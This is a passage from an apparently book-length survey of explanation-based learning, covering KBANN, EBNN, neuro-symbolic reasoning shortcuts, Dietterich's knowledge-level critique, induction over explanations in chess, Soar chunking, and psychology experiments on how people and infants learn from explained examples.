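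In 1992 Pazzani and Kibler tested FOCL on recognizing legal positions in a chess endgame. Its starting theory was right 76 per cent of the time. With 60 examples, a similar learner without a theory reached 86 per cent, and FOCL reached 94 per cent. On a telephone network problem, the theory alone was right 95 per cent of the time. With 500 examples, the learner without a theory reached 90 per cent, and FOCL reached 98 per cent.

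### Turning rules into a network

KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) turns a theory into a neural network and then trains it. A neural network consists of units that each add up weighted signals from other units and produce an output between 0 and 1. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, gave each conclusion in the theory its own unit and linked it to the units for its conditions. Each of these links has a weight of 4, or −4 if the condition contains NOT. The conclusion's unit has a threshold of 4 × (P − ½) for a rule with P positive conditions.

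The rule that a light object with a handle is liftable has two conditions, so its threshold is 6:

| Conditions that hold | Total signal | Signal minus threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| One | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

The network therefore starts out giving the same answers as the rules. KBANN then adds links with weights near zero and input units for features the rules do not mention. Training adjusts every weight to reduce errors on the examples. It can strengthen a link the rules lacked or weaken a condition that turns out not to matter.

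Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before a gene. The network had to decide whether each of 106 sequences, all 57 letters long, contained a promoter, and half of them did. The theory, which Michiel Noordewier drew from the biological literature, required particular patterns of letters at particular positions, such as CTTGAC starting 37 places before the gene. On its own, the theory classified every sequence as a non-promoter, so it was right on half of them, no better than chance.

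The experimenters trained on 105 sequences, tested on the one they had left out, and repeated this for all 106. These are the error counts from the first version of the experiment, by Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990), in *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*:

| Method | Errors on 106 sequences |
|---|---|
| Theory alone | 53 |
| ID3, which learns decision trees | 19 |
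| Nearest neighbour, which copies the most similar example | 13 |
| A biologist's hand-built filters | 12 |
| Plain neural network | 8 |
| KBANN | 4 |

A difference of four sequences is small. For the 1994 paper, Towell and Shavlik repeated the test with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of initial weights, training 11,660 networks of each kind. KBANN still did better than the plain networks, and the difference was statistically significant.

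KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the plain network's with small training sets, but only about four points lower with 80 examples. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, whereas the plain network needed more than 50. KBANN also beat EITHER by at least five points throughout. Part of that lead came from the training method, since plain networks beat the tree-learning program inside EITHER, but KBANN also gained proportionally more from the theory than EITHER did.

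KBANN's advantage could have come from the shape of its network rather than the content of the rules, so Towell and Shavlik built networks with the same units and links but random weights. These did worse than KBANN on new sequences, so the rules' content mattered. The theory was useless as a classifier because it required exact matches, but it did identify positions worth examining.

In a second task, the networks had to find the boundaries in DNA where a cell cuts out superfluous stretches. The theory for this task was weaker, and although it classified 61 per cent of the examples correctly, it did so mostly by answering "neither" when asked which of the two kinds of boundary a sequence contained. With few training examples, KBANN was far more accurate than the plain network, but with the largest training set, of more than 2,000 examples, its error rate was two percentage points higher.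 Towell and Shavlik suggested that a theory can keep a network from finding a solution very different from the theory.

KBANN accepts only rules without variables, so it could not represent the stacking rule, which relates any object to any other. Training also turns the rules into weighted sums that people find hard to read, and recovering rules from the weights became a separate research problem.

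### Learning slopes as well as values

In explanation-based neural network learning (EBNN), which Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun introduced in 1993, the domain theory is a set of neural networks trained on earlier tasks. EBNN uses these networks to explain each new example. From the explanation, it calculates a slope for each feature, which is the rate at which the predicted result would change if that feature changed slightly from its value in the example.

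Slopes add information about how much each feature matters, as the box on the end table shows. Suppose the learner has to predict how much lighter the box is than the table. By the stacking theory, this is 5 − v × d, where v is the box's volume and d its density. When v is 1 and d is 0.1, the value is 4.9. The slope for volume is −0.1 and the slope for density is −1, so near this example a small change in density matters ten times as much as an equal change in volume. The slope for colour is zero, so EBNN trains the new network to give the same prediction when the colour changes, whereas EBG would drop colour from its rule.

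The new network learns from each example by reducing this error:

error = (observed value − network's value)² + μ × Σ(theory's slope − network's slope)²

The sum covers all the features. The weight μ determines how much the theory counts for this example:

μ = 1 − |theory's value − observed value| / c

The constant c keeps μ between 0 and 1. With c set to 5, if a scale shows a difference of 4.4 where the theory predicted 4.9, then μ is 0.9 and the slopes count heavily. If the scale shows 0.9 instead, μ falls to 0.2 and the network learns mainly from the example's value. EBNN can therefore give a theory's slopes a large weight in one region and a small weight in another. But if a theory predicts the right value by luck, μ will be high even when the slopes are wrong.

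Mitchell and Thrun tested EBNN on a simulated robot that learned by trial and error to reach a target. The theory consisted of networks that predicted the effects of the robot's actions, trained on more or less data to vary their accuracy. With accurate networks, the robot learned from far fewer attempts than it did without a theory. The advantage shrank as the networks got worse, and with the worst networks the robot learned about as well as it did with no theory. This matches the purpose of μ, although a good theory is easy to learn for a simulated robot with a few possible actions.

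Thrun later applied EBNN to chess, using a network trained on expert games to predict how a position would develop. His program, NeuroChess, won some games against the conventional program GNU Chess but lost most of them. This learned theory was quick to use but much weaker than the rules of the game.

### When a rough theory helps

In the chess, telephone and promoter experiments, a rough theory combined with data did better than either alone. Even the promoter rules, which performed worst on their own, halved the network's errors. They helped by narrowing the learner's search, which is most valuable when examples are few. With enough examples, a plain learner can find the relevant features without help, and it can then overtake one that began from a theory, as happened with the DNA boundaries.

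These results may overstate how well the method works, because researchers publish theories that are worth repairing. The promoter data also became a standard test for such programs, and with only 106 sequences, researchers can easily adjust a system until it does well on them. A theory with a few exact conditions that are too strict is also easier to repair than one that omits the main cause. Looking back, Mooney and Shavlik concluded that the research showed improved accuracy in a range of domains but never had the lasting impact of some other work of its time.

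### Neural networks with fixed rules

Recent *neuro-symbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, often leave the rules unchanged. AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, proves geometry theorems using correct rules, but a proof may depend on adding a point or line to the original diagram, and the possible additions are unlimited. A language model suggests additions, and a separate program applies the rules. A poor suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, so the system deals with an intractable theory without approximating it. It solved 84 per cent of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54 per cent for its predecessor.

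In other systems the rules are fixed and a neural network learns to recognize the facts they mention. Suppose a driving program has the rule that it must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the network learns from pictures labelled only "stop" or "go". The network may classify pedestrians as red lights. The program's answers will still be right, because the rule leads to "stop" either way. The error appears only when someone reuses the network with a different rule. If the new rule lets an ambulance pass red lights, the ambulance will drive at a pedestrian that the network has classified as a red light.

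Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*, and Emanuele Marconato and colleagues published an introduction to it in 2025. Labelling some pictures with the facts themselves, here "pedestrian" or "red light", can prevent it, but takes more work than labelling the answers. With the pail-cup, the learner could tell from the failed attempt to drink that something was wrong, but in the driving example the rule is correct and every training answer is right, so the program has no failure to explain.

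## Whether proof from known rules can yield new knowledge

A learner that repairs a faulty theory gains a new belief. It is less clear what a learner gains when its theory is already correct, because the theory implies every rule that EBG can derive from it. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, argued that such a learner gains only speed.

### Dietterich's argument

Dietterich started from a proposal by Allen Newell, one of Soar's designers, for describing a program without looking inside it. An observer credits the program with goals and knowledge that would make its behaviour rational, then predicts that it will do whatever it knows will serve its goals. Newell called this level of description the *knowledge level*.

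Dietterich's example was a monkey in a room with a chair and some bananas hanging out of reach. If the monkey wants the bananas and knows it can push the chair, climb it and grasp things, we can predict that it will get the bananas. The prediction works only if the monkey combines these facts into a plan. Knowledge-level descriptions therefore assume that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, which is called the *deductive closure* of its knowledge.

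Applied to EBG, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent knows a fact if someone has told it the fact, or if the fact follows logically from other things it knows, however long the inference would take.
2. The learner has its domain theory and the definition of the goal concept from the start.
3. Every rule that EBG produces follows logically from these.
4. The learner therefore knew each rule before it saw the example.
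5. *Knowledge-level learning* means coming to know something that one did not know before.
6. EBG is therefore not knowledge-level learning. It lets the learner reach the same conclusions faster.

Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, applied this to the stacking problem. Even before seeing any examples, the program could decide whether any two objects were safe to stack, given unlimited time. After training, it would give the same answers. He thought the same was true of chunking.

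### Three classes of learning program

Dietterich divided learning programs into three classes. In one, *symbol-level learning*, a program becomes faster but its knowledge does not change. He put LEX2 in this class because its operators and search procedure would eventually solve any solvable integral without the learned rules.

In *deductive knowledge-level learning*, a program receives facts from outside and can then also infer whatever follows from them. One example is MRS, a database that can draw inferences. MRS may contain the rule that all men are mortal, but it cannot infer that Homer is mortal until someone enters the fact that Homer is a man.

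In *nondeductive knowledge-level learning*, a program adopts beliefs that do not follow from anything it knows. AQ11, a similarity-based program, belongs here. Suppose it sees three objects:

| Object | Pretty? |
|---|---|
| Small red square | Yes |
| Big black circle | Yes |
| Small black circle | No |

AQ11 may conclude that all big or red things are pretty. The examples don't imply this, and "big or square" would fit them equally well.

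We could turn this leap into a deduction by assuming that AQ11 started with some knowledge, for instance that either everything big or red is pretty, or everything big or black is. The small black circle would then rule out "big or black". But AQ11 also learned to diagnose 15 soybean diseases from 290 plants, so by the same reasoning it must have started with some knowledge about soybeans. Dietterich found this absurd. He conjectured that nobody could restate the usual biases of similarity-based programs, such as a preference for short rules, as one fixed set of beliefs about the world. If he was right, Ellman's later suggestion to write out these biases as a starting theory can work only in special cases, such as when the program chooses from a finite list of possible rules.

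"Knowledge" in this scheme need not be well founded. Dietterich imagined a program that generates random strings of bits, reads each one as a statement in logic where it can, and believes any statement that doesn't contradict what it already believes. By his definition, this program learns at the knowledge level, but a chess player who works out a correct strategy from the rules does not.

### The rules of chess

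Mitchell and colleagues considered the objection in the paper that introduced EBG, which they submitted before Dietterich wrote his. They accepted that EBG only makes explicit what the learner implicitly knows, but thought this description "somewhat misleading". The rules of chess imply the best strategy, so anyone who knows the rules knows it in principle, yet learning to play well is far from trivial.

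According to this reply, Dietterich's argument is valid but less important than it appears. Checkers shows how far knowing something in principle can be from actually knowing it. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, after working towards the result with many computers since 1989. The rules had always implied this result, so on Dietterich's definition anyone who had learned the rules already knew it.

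Dietterich himself found it "very unsatisfying" that a grand master should know no more than a novice. He suggested treating the grand master as two systems. One knows the rules and could, given unlimited time, search through every possible game. The other stores familiar board positions and whether each is good or bad. Study adds to this store, so the second system learns at the knowledge level, although the grand master as a whole does not. Whether a learner counts as learning at the knowledge level therefore depends on what the observer includes in the learner.

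Another solution is to drop the assumption that agents know everything that follows from what they know. *Machine Learning*, a survey Dietterich wrote a few years later, describes how Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern do this. They separate an agent's implicit beliefs, which are its deductive closure, from its explicit beliefs, which it is aware of. We might count a program's belief as explicit if the program has stored it or can compute it within a fixed time.

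On this definition, EBG does add beliefs. Proving the box safe to stack takes four rules, so a program with time to apply only three doesn't explicitly believe that the stack is safe. After learning, it can prove this with one rule.

But Dietterich noted that this definition no longer distinguishes a faster inference from a new rule learned from examples. A time limit also makes each belief depend on everything else the program has stored. In PRODIGY, a correct rule could take more time than it saved, so adding one could push other conclusions past the limit and leave the program with less knowledge.

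Assuming unlimited time is still useful for showing what a program could never conclude, however fast it became. The stacking program, for example, could never discover that a light object can crack a glass table top, because its definition of a safe stack leaves this out.

### Conclusions that go beyond the proof

Dietterich's argument covers a learned rule only as far as the proof supports it, and many programs use their rules for more than that. *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning* (Flann and Dietterich, 1989) gives LEX2 as an example. LEX2 proves that moving the constant outside the integral sign leads to a solution, not that it is the best step, but it then stores a rule to *prefer* this step for every integral the proof covers. For the integral of 0x⁴, the rule still leads to the right answer, but multiplying by the zero is quicker.

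Pazzani's OCCAM also concluded more than it had proved. Given an account of a country that threatened to stop selling another country an essential product, it proved that this was coercion, meaning getting one's way by a threat. It then took the conditions of the proof as the definition of an economic sanction, although its theory of coercion did not imply that sanctions were exactly the cases that met those conditions.

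Flann and Dietterich treated this as a learning problem in its own right. The learner has a theory that defines a broad concept, and a teacher gives it examples of a narrower one. The learner has to find out what sets the narrower concept apart. In their method, *induction over explanations* (IOE), the theory identifies the features worth comparing and the examples determine which values matter. They illustrated it with three cups:

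| Cup | Sides | Bottom | Why a person can grasp it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plastic | Plastic | Small insulated cylinder |
| 2 | Plastic | Metal | Handle |
| 3 | China | China | Handle |

IOE has three steps:

1. Prove from the theory that each example is a cup.
2. Keep the part of the proof that all the examples share, and generalize it as in EBG. The result has variables for details such as the material of the sides and the material of the bottom.
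3. Look up the value of each variable in each example. If a variable has the same value every time, fix it. If two variables always match each other, require them to be equal.

IOE learns a concept of cups with plastic sides from cups 1 and 2, and a concept of cups made of a single material from cups 1 and 3. Neither restriction appears in the theory, which requires only that the materials be light and hold liquid. EBG can produce two definitions from this theory, one for each way of being graspable. A version of EBG that keeps the shared part of several proofs can produce a third, which leaves the way of grasping open, while IOE can produce 58 definitions.

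### Forks and skewers

Flann and Dietterich tested the method on chess. They tried to teach it the concept of a check that leads to a bad exchange, in which the king is in check and the opponent can win material whatever the king's side does. They also tried to teach it four special cases of this concept. One is the knight fork, in which a knight attacks the king and another piece at once. The king has to escape, and the knight then takes the other piece.

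The table gives the number of random examples IOE needed to have a 90 or 99 per cent chance of learning each concept exactly.

| Concept | What it adds to the broad concept | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight fork | One knight gives the check and makes the capture | 5 | 8 |
| Skewer | One bishop, rook or queen does both, and the captured piece stands behind the king | 6 | 9 |
| Sliding fork | One bishop, rook or queen does both | 7 | 14 |
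| Any king fork | One piece of any kind does both | 21–22 | 35 |
| Check with a bad exchange | Nothing | 22 | 38 |

IOE learned all five concepts. EBG and the version that compares several proofs could correctly learn only the broad one, even with more examples. The rules of chess never require the piece that gives check to be the piece that captures, so no proof contains that condition. A programmer could add a special rule for moves by a checking piece, but would already have to know what the learner was supposed to discover.

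Flann and Dietterich repeated the tests with a second set of chess rules, which Stuart Russell had written for another purpose, to see how much the results depended on the wording of the theory. IOE needed almost the same number of examples with either set. EBG's multi-example version needed 25 examples with Flann's rules and 37 with Russell's to have a 99 per cent chance of learning the broad concept.

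IOE assumes that a pattern in all the examples is not a coincidence, so it needs enough examples to break the accidental patterns. Suppose that k details should be free to vary, and that each has d equally likely values. The chance that a given detail has the same value in all m examples is 1/dᵐ⁻¹, so the chance that none of the k details does is

(1 − 1/dᵐ⁻¹)ᵏ

With ten details that can each take eight values, this probability is 85 per cent after three examples and 98 per cent after four. With two values each, it is 26 per cent after four examples and 92 per cent after eight.

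Rare values slow learning much more. Only about one king fork in ten involves a knight, and until IOE encounters such a fork, it treats all king forks as sliding forks. The chance of seeing no knight in 22 examples is 0.9²², or just under 10 per cent, which fits the 21 or 22 examples in the table.

Flann and Dietterich also reported that ID3, a program that learns decision trees without a theory, needed 3,327 examples to learn the knight fork with 90 per cent accuracy. This comparison exaggerates the value of the theory, because they described each position to ID3 only by the locations of three pieces in binary code, an encoding they acknowledged was poor. They did not test whether knowing the five concepts would improve a program's play. But the experiments show that a correct theory can leave a concept undetermined and still make it learnable from a few examples.

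### How Soar stored facts it did not know

In IOE, the new knowledge comes from comparing examples after the proofs are complete. *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* (Rosenbloom and Aasman, 1990) describes how Soar could acquire new facts through chunking itself.

Suppose Soar has to learn to answer the string KEV with BUP. If it copies BUP from the input while working on a subgoal, the trace leads back to the input, so the chunk amounts to "if BUP is present, recall BUP". This chunk is useless because BUP won't be present when Soar needs to recall it.

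Soar instead builds BUP again from letters it can already produce. The input guides the choice of letters through preferences, which Soar leaves out of its trace, so the chunk's conditions don't include the input. In the lamp example this omission led a program to blame the wrong part, but here it makes the chunk useful. Soar then makes the result depend on KEV, and the chunk becomes "if the cue is KEV, recall BUP".

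The letters alone are no evidence for this pairing. Soar could have built any of 17,576 three-letter strings, and only the input determined that the right one was BUP. The new knowledge therefore came from the person who supplied the pair, and chunking stored it in a usable form. Dietterich's scheme covers this as a case of receiving a fact from outside.

Rosenbloom and Aasman's more general idea was to let a domain theory contain statements that the program can use in an explanation but does not yet believe. Suppose a program believes that dolphins are fish, and someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. It can explain this using the statements that dolphins are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded. Fred's case then gives it a reason to believe that dolphins are mammals, though not a conclusive one, because some fish, such as the opah, are also warm-blooded.

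They used this point against the claim that EBG is only partial evaluation, which needs no example. The claim holds if the program already believes its whole theory. If it doesn't, the example determines which of the possible explanations the program should accept.

Soar could also learn a general concept this way. In one test, it had to learn which objects were "good" from their mobility, shape and size. It knew, for instance, that wheeled and tracked things are mobile and that squares are regular polygons. From the first good object it stored every description that might belong to the concept, and later examples removed some of them:

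| Example | Mobility | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: wheeled, square, large | Any, mobile or wheeled | Any, polygon, regular or square | Any or large |
| Good: tracked, ellipse, large | Any or mobile | Any | Any or large |
| Not good: stationary, rectangle, large | Mobile | Any | Any or large |

Explanations contributed less to this process than the name of the method implies. Soar can run its rules but cannot read them, so it couldn't use a chunk's conditions as a description of the concept. Rosenbloom and Aasman had to write rules as data and program a second, slower form of EBL to work with them. They then gave Soar a small wheeled circle, along with rules implying that wheeled things are fast and that fast things with a conic shape are good. Soar dropped "large" from the concept because the explanation doesn't mention size, but the example alone would have been enough, since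 the object was small. A large circle would have been a better test, because only the explanation could have shown that size didn't matter.

### Which lessons the theory already contains

EBG's stacking rule already follows from the theory the program started with, as do PRODIGY's rules for rejecting a choice that must fail and the clauses a SAT solver learns from a conflict. In each case, the example or failure only affects which consequence the program works out and stores. Storing it can save a great deal of time, but it cannot correct the theory or add anything that doesn't already follow from it.

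An explanation can yield knowledge that the theory does not already imply when part of the explanation comes from outside the theory. Instructo-Soar needed its instructor to tell it that red blocks were explosive, and could then deduce its broader rule. ODYSSEUS had to guess its missing medical rule from the physician's question. A program also needs outside evidence to learn a particular person's goals, since general rules about people do not imply what that person wants.

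The same lesson can contain both kinds of conclusion. In LEAP's rule about the three NOR gates, the circuit's correctness followed from the laws of logic, but the preference for it came only from the designer. A later user can check the logic but cannot tell from the rule why the designer preferred that circuit.

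## Explanation-based generalization in people

Dietterich's argument was about what a program gains by proving things from its own theory. Whether people learn this way is a separate question. In May 1987, Ellman wrote that an experiment on it "would be a worthwhile contribution". A technical report by Ahn and colleagues, dated the same month, described four such experiments.

The idea that people are explanation-based learners combines three claims: that they use what they already know when they learn a new concept, that they can form a general concept from one case, and that they do this by something like a proof. Any of these could be true without the others. A child who burns a hand on one stove and then avoids all stoves has generalized from one case without a theory of heat. A physician who reads two hundred case records with a theory of the disease in mind is using prior knowledge,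 but is learning from many cases.

### The savings club

Ahn and colleagues wrote three short stories about plans that students at the University of Illinois were unlikely to know. In one, four friends each want something expensive, but each can spare only $60 every three months. They draw numbers from a hat to decide who gets the money first. In February they pool their money, and Joe, who drew number one, spends the $240 on a car stereo. Sue gets the $240 in May, Tom in August and Jane in November. Koreans call this arrangement a *kyeah*. The other stories were about selling copies of a stolen collectable and about a swindler who poses as a bank examiner. The researchers discarded the data of students who had already heard of the plans.

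A reader can work out why the club succeeds. Each friend saving alone would have had to wait until November, whereas pooling gets three of them their purchases sooner and Jane loses nothing. The same would be true for six friends, or for other goods and shops. But everyone has to pay the same amount, and the friends have to trust each other, because Joe has his stereo in February and still owes three payments.

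Before running the experiments, the researchers used this kind of reasoning to list eight details of the story that could change and eight conditions that had to hold. They did this by hand because the stories were too complex for GENESIS, the program they were proposing as a model of people.

| What the students did | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Described the method in general terms | 11 | Stated 84% of the conditions and generalized 88% of the changeable details |
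| Wrote a new story that used the method | 8 had read the story, 7 a general description | Kept 90% of the conditions, against 87% |
| Answered yes-or-no questions about the method | 10 had read the story, 7 a general description | 83% correct, against 81% |
| Answered questions a day later, without warning | 17 | 84% correct on the method, 60% on details of the story |

In the second and third experiments, students who had read one example did about as well as students who had read an explicit description of the method. Many of the wrong answers in the third experiment came from sound reasoning. One student said the number of meetings did not have to equal the number of people, since the group could collect money every week and pay it out once a month. The researchers marked this as an error, although the student's plan was more general than theirs.

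The fourth experiment was meant to show that people generalize while they read, not only when someone questions them. The students remembered the method much better than the particulars, on which guessing would have scored 50 per cent. But a student who remembered only that some friends pooled their money and took turns could still have worked out the next day that the number four didn't matter.

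The groups were small, and no group answered the questions without reading anything, so it is unclear how well students could have answered from common sense alone. The scoring of the first experiment was also generous, because the researchers counted a detail as generalized if a student's description left it out.

### When one example is enough

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, found that reading one story was usually not enough for people to apply its principle to a new problem. In their story, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. Readers then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Summarizing the story, reading the principle in words or seeing a diagram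 did little to help. Reading two such stories and comparing them worked much better.

Ahn and colleagues replied that an explanation-based program would fail here too. Its method keeps the basic structure of the plan, so from the fortress story it would learn to capture a fortress by attacking from all sides at once, but not an idea broad enough to cover both soldiers and rays. They also accepted that some concepts cannot be learned this way because nothing explains them. Many features of a wedding or a birthday party are conventions, and a guest cannot deduce from one wedding which of them the next will share.

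Ahn and Brewer compared explanation with repetition directly in *Similarity-Based and Explanation-Based Learning of Explanatory and Nonexplanatory Information* (1988). They used the potlatch, a ceremony among peoples of the northwest coast of North America in which a chief gives away valuables to raise his status. Fifty-two students read an account of one potlatch that left out its purpose, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about potlatches in general. Each student then read one of four versions of a second passage, with 13 students per version, and answered the questions again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the second passage.

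| Subject of the question | Similar potlatch | Different potlatch | Different potlatch, with background | General account, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A condition with a reason, such as the rise in the host's status | 54 → 54 | 44 → 54 | 54 → 77 | 52 → 87 |
| A changeable detail with a reason, such as which valuables he gives away | 44 → 46 | 48 → 48 | 54 → 81 | 50 → 77 |
| A custom, such as the host looking at his guests before the dancing | 77 → 81 | 75 → 69 | 73 → 65 | 88 → 65 |
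| An incidental detail, such as the gate the guests use | 29 → 27 | 29 → 81 | 33 → 58 | 13 → 39 |

The students learned from a second potlatch with different details that the gate didn't matter, but they learned almost nothing from it about the parts of the ceremony that had a reason. Their scores on those parts rose substantially only when the passage included background knowledge.

In the first round, before they had read the background, the students treated both customs and incidental details as necessary in about three-quarters of their answers, which was correct only for the customs. They seem to have assumed that most of what they couldn't explain was part of the ceremony. After reading the background, they became less sure of the customs, and their scores on them fell. Ahn and Brewer hadn't predicted this, but an explanation-based program would also drop a custom such as the host's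 glance at his guests, because the glance does nothing for his status.

This experiment supports the importance of knowledge more strongly than it supports learning from one case. No group read about a single potlatch together with its background. The background passages also nearly gave away some answers, since they mentioned that the host's status rose with the value of his gifts.

The fullest study, *Schema Acquisition from a Single Example* (Ahn, Brewer and Mooney, 1992), again compared learning by similarity with learning by explanation. Its second experiment found explanation-based learning across a variety of materials and tests, but its first found significant learning of this kind only when students actively used the background information they had been given during the experiment. EBG uses any rule in its domain theory that completes the proof, whereas a student can read that two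 chiefs claim the same family title and never connect this with the gifts. The savings club may have been easier because its readers already had years of practice in reasoning about money and friends.

One example therefore seems to be enough when the concept has a causal structure, the learner already has the knowledge to explain it and uses that knowledge, and the new cases are of much the same kind as the example.

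### Beliefs that don't add up to a proof

Pazzani, who built OCCAM, asked whether knowledge also affects how fast people learn from many examples. *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition* (Pazzani, 1990) describes an experiment in which each picture showed an adult or a child with a balloon. The balloon was small or large, and yellow or another colour, and in some pictures the person was stretching it. One group had to predict whether the balloon would inflate, and another whether the picture belonged to a category with a meaningless name. *Are Concepts Consistent with Prior Knowledge*, a slide from Pazzani's group, lists "small and yellow" and "adult or stretching" as the two rules that people had to discover.

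People usually learn rules with "and" faster than rules with "or", and so did the participants who learned a meaningless category. Participants who predicted whether a balloon would inflate learned the "or" rule, "adult or stretching", faster than the "and" rule, so their knowledge of balloons affected learning more than the rule's logical form did.

This knowledge would not support a proof, though. Most people believe that adults can blow harder than children and that stretching a balloon makes it easier to inflate. These beliefs are consistent with both "adult and stretching" and "adult or stretching", so people could tell which was right only from the pictures. To model what people did, Pazzani had to extend explanation-based learning to cover such imprecise knowledge.

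In *Learning Sets of Related Concepts*, Hume and Pazzani taught people several causally related concepts. People learned faster and made fewer errors when the concepts were logically consistent with one another than when they only shared the same relevant features. *Experiment 1 Results*, a slide on a similar comparison, gives averages of 27.6 trials for the logical set and 50.4 for the other, a difference that is significant only on a one-sided test. According to the slide, people also made too many errors for explanation-based learning to account for. Someone who could derive the last concept from the earlier ones should have needed hardly any trials to learn it.

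A little knowledge can help even when most of a category is arbitrary. Kaplan and Murphy (2000), in *Category Learning With Minimal Prior Knowledge*, found that people learned faster even if only one of the six features in each example was related to anything they knew.

### Students who explain to themselves

The researchers in these experiments decided what knowledge people had, whereas Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded how students used their knowledge when they studied on their own. In 1989 they reported on eight students learning mechanics from a college textbook, who talked aloud while reading worked examples and then solved problems. The four who did best got 82 per cent of the problems right and had produced about 15 explanations per example, while the other four got 46 per cent right and had produced about three. Many of the explanations justified a step from principles in the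 text or worked out when the step would apply. The better students also noticed more often that they hadn't understood something. The weaker students returned to the examples much more while solving problems, looking for something to copy.

Researchers call this the *self-explanation effect*. The 1989 evidence for it was a correlation among eight people, and stronger students may simply talk more. In 1994, Chi and others tested the effect by prompting 14 eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a passage on the circulatory system to themselves, while ten others read the passage twice. The prompted students improved by 32 percentage points from the first test to the second, and the others by 22. In 2018, a meta-analysis of 64 research reports, by Kiran Bisra and colleagues, found that prompting had a moderate average benefit of about half a standard deviation.

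VanLehn, Jones and Chi built a program, Cascade, to explain the effect, and described it in 1992. An earlier model, in which a learner filled the gap in an otherwise complete explanation, had not fitted the recordings well. That is roughly how ODYSSEUS learned from physicians. Cascade works as follows:

1. It tries to derive each line of a worked example from the rules of physics it already has.
2. When it has no rule for a step, it reaches an impasse, as Soar does.
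3. It then tries overly general rules, which are common-sense guesses that are often false.
4. If one of these explains the line, Cascade stores a narrower version of it as a new rule of physics.
5. When it later solves problems, it uses its record of the examples to choose which rule to try next.

Suppose a textbook example treats the pull at the top of a string as equal to the pull at the bottom, and the learner doesn't know why. The learner may have a vague rule that the parts of a thing share the properties of the whole. This rule is false for length, but it explains the step in the example, so the learner adopts the narrower rule that tension is the same throughout a string. The new rule is useful, but the learner hasn't proved it, and it fails for a heavy rope.

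Cascade's simulations reproduced the self-explanation effect only when the program learned both new rules and which rule to try. A simulated student that skips explaining an example doesn't reach the impasse where it could have found the missing rule. This accounts for the difference between Chi's two groups without assuming that one reasoned better, but it does not show that the students made the same guesses as the program.

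### Looking for a pattern

Asking people to explain examples can help them generalize even when they know no rules from which to derive those examples, which suggests that explaining is more than derivation from known rules. Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo (2010) tested people on a subject they knew nothing about. They showed people eight drawings of robots, some labelled "glorps" and the others "drents". Body shape predicted the label for most of the robots. The feet all looked different, but every glorp's feet were pointed underneath and every drent's were flat. People prompted to explain why each robot might belong to its category discovered the pattern in the feet more often than people who only described the robots, and used it more often to classify new ones, but they remembered less about the individual robots.

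Nobody has a theory that implies glorps have pointed feet. On Williams and Lombrozo's account, a good explanation shows that a case is an instance of a broad pattern, so a person trying to explain a case looks for a broad pattern that it fits. A demand for explanation therefore prompts a kind of similarity-based learning.

Prior knowledge still affects what people learn by explaining. Williams and Lombrozo (2013), in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, also varied whether the category labels let people connect the robots with something they knew. People who had informative labels and had to explain were the most likely to find the pattern that fitted their knowledge, but no more likely than others to find several patterns. Knowledge had less effect when people believed it was irrelevant to how the categories would generalize. The researchers interpret these results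 to mean that people use their knowledge to judge which patterns are likely to hold beyond the cases in front of them.

This account also implies that explaining should impair learning when the obvious pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder tested this in 2013, in one experiment about vehicles and another about people. Learners classified a small set of items and received feedback. When a pattern covered all the items, explaining helped or did no harm. When the pattern had exceptions, those who explained learned more slowly and made more errors, because they kept applying the pattern instead of memorizing each item.

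In a 2025 paper, Ryan Liu and colleagues gave language models a similar task, with ten vehicles to learn and a pattern that had exceptions. GPT-4o needed about three passes through the list when it answered directly and more than twelve when it reasoned step by step first. This does not replicate the 2013 experiments, which tested people, but it suggests that the hazard comes from the task as much as from human psychology.

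An explanation-based program fails differently, because an exception to one of its rules means that its theory is wrong. The people in these experiments had no theory. They were guessing that a pattern existed, and prompting them to explain made them keep believing their guess.

### Infants and lopsided boxes

Renée Baillargeon and Gerald DeJong argued in 2017 that infants learn some rules about physical objects by EBL. Their account has four steps:

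1. An infant has a rule that works for most objects it has seen. By about eleven months, one such rule is that an object is stable if at least half of its bottom surface rests on something.
2. The infant sees an outcome that the rule gets wrong. A lopsided box falls, although half of its bottom is on the base, because most of the box sticks out over the edge.
3. The infant explains the outcome with what it knows about objects and support, and turns the explanation into a candidate rule that mentions only the features the explanation used. The new rule is that at least half of the *whole object* must have support.
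4. It checks the candidate on a few more cases and adopts it if it holds.

Experimenters tested the account on 260 infants aged 11 and 12 months. The infants watched the experimenters place lopsided objects on a base, and then saw still displays of a new object on a new base. Researchers in this field measure how long infants look, assuming that they look longer at things that violate their expectations. Twelve-month-olds learned the new rule from as few as two examples, and eleven-month-olds from three. When the experimenters made the outcomes hard to explain, the infants did not learn the rule.

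This comparison is the most direct evidence for EBL in people, because infants learned a rule from the same kind of event only when they could explain it. The evidence is still indirect, since infants cannot report an explanation and longer looking may have other causes. The infants also needed more than one example. In Baillargeon and DeJong's account, the extra examples serve to check the rule, which is useful when the learner's theory may be wrong. EBG omits this check because it assumes its proof is correct.

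### How close it comes to proof

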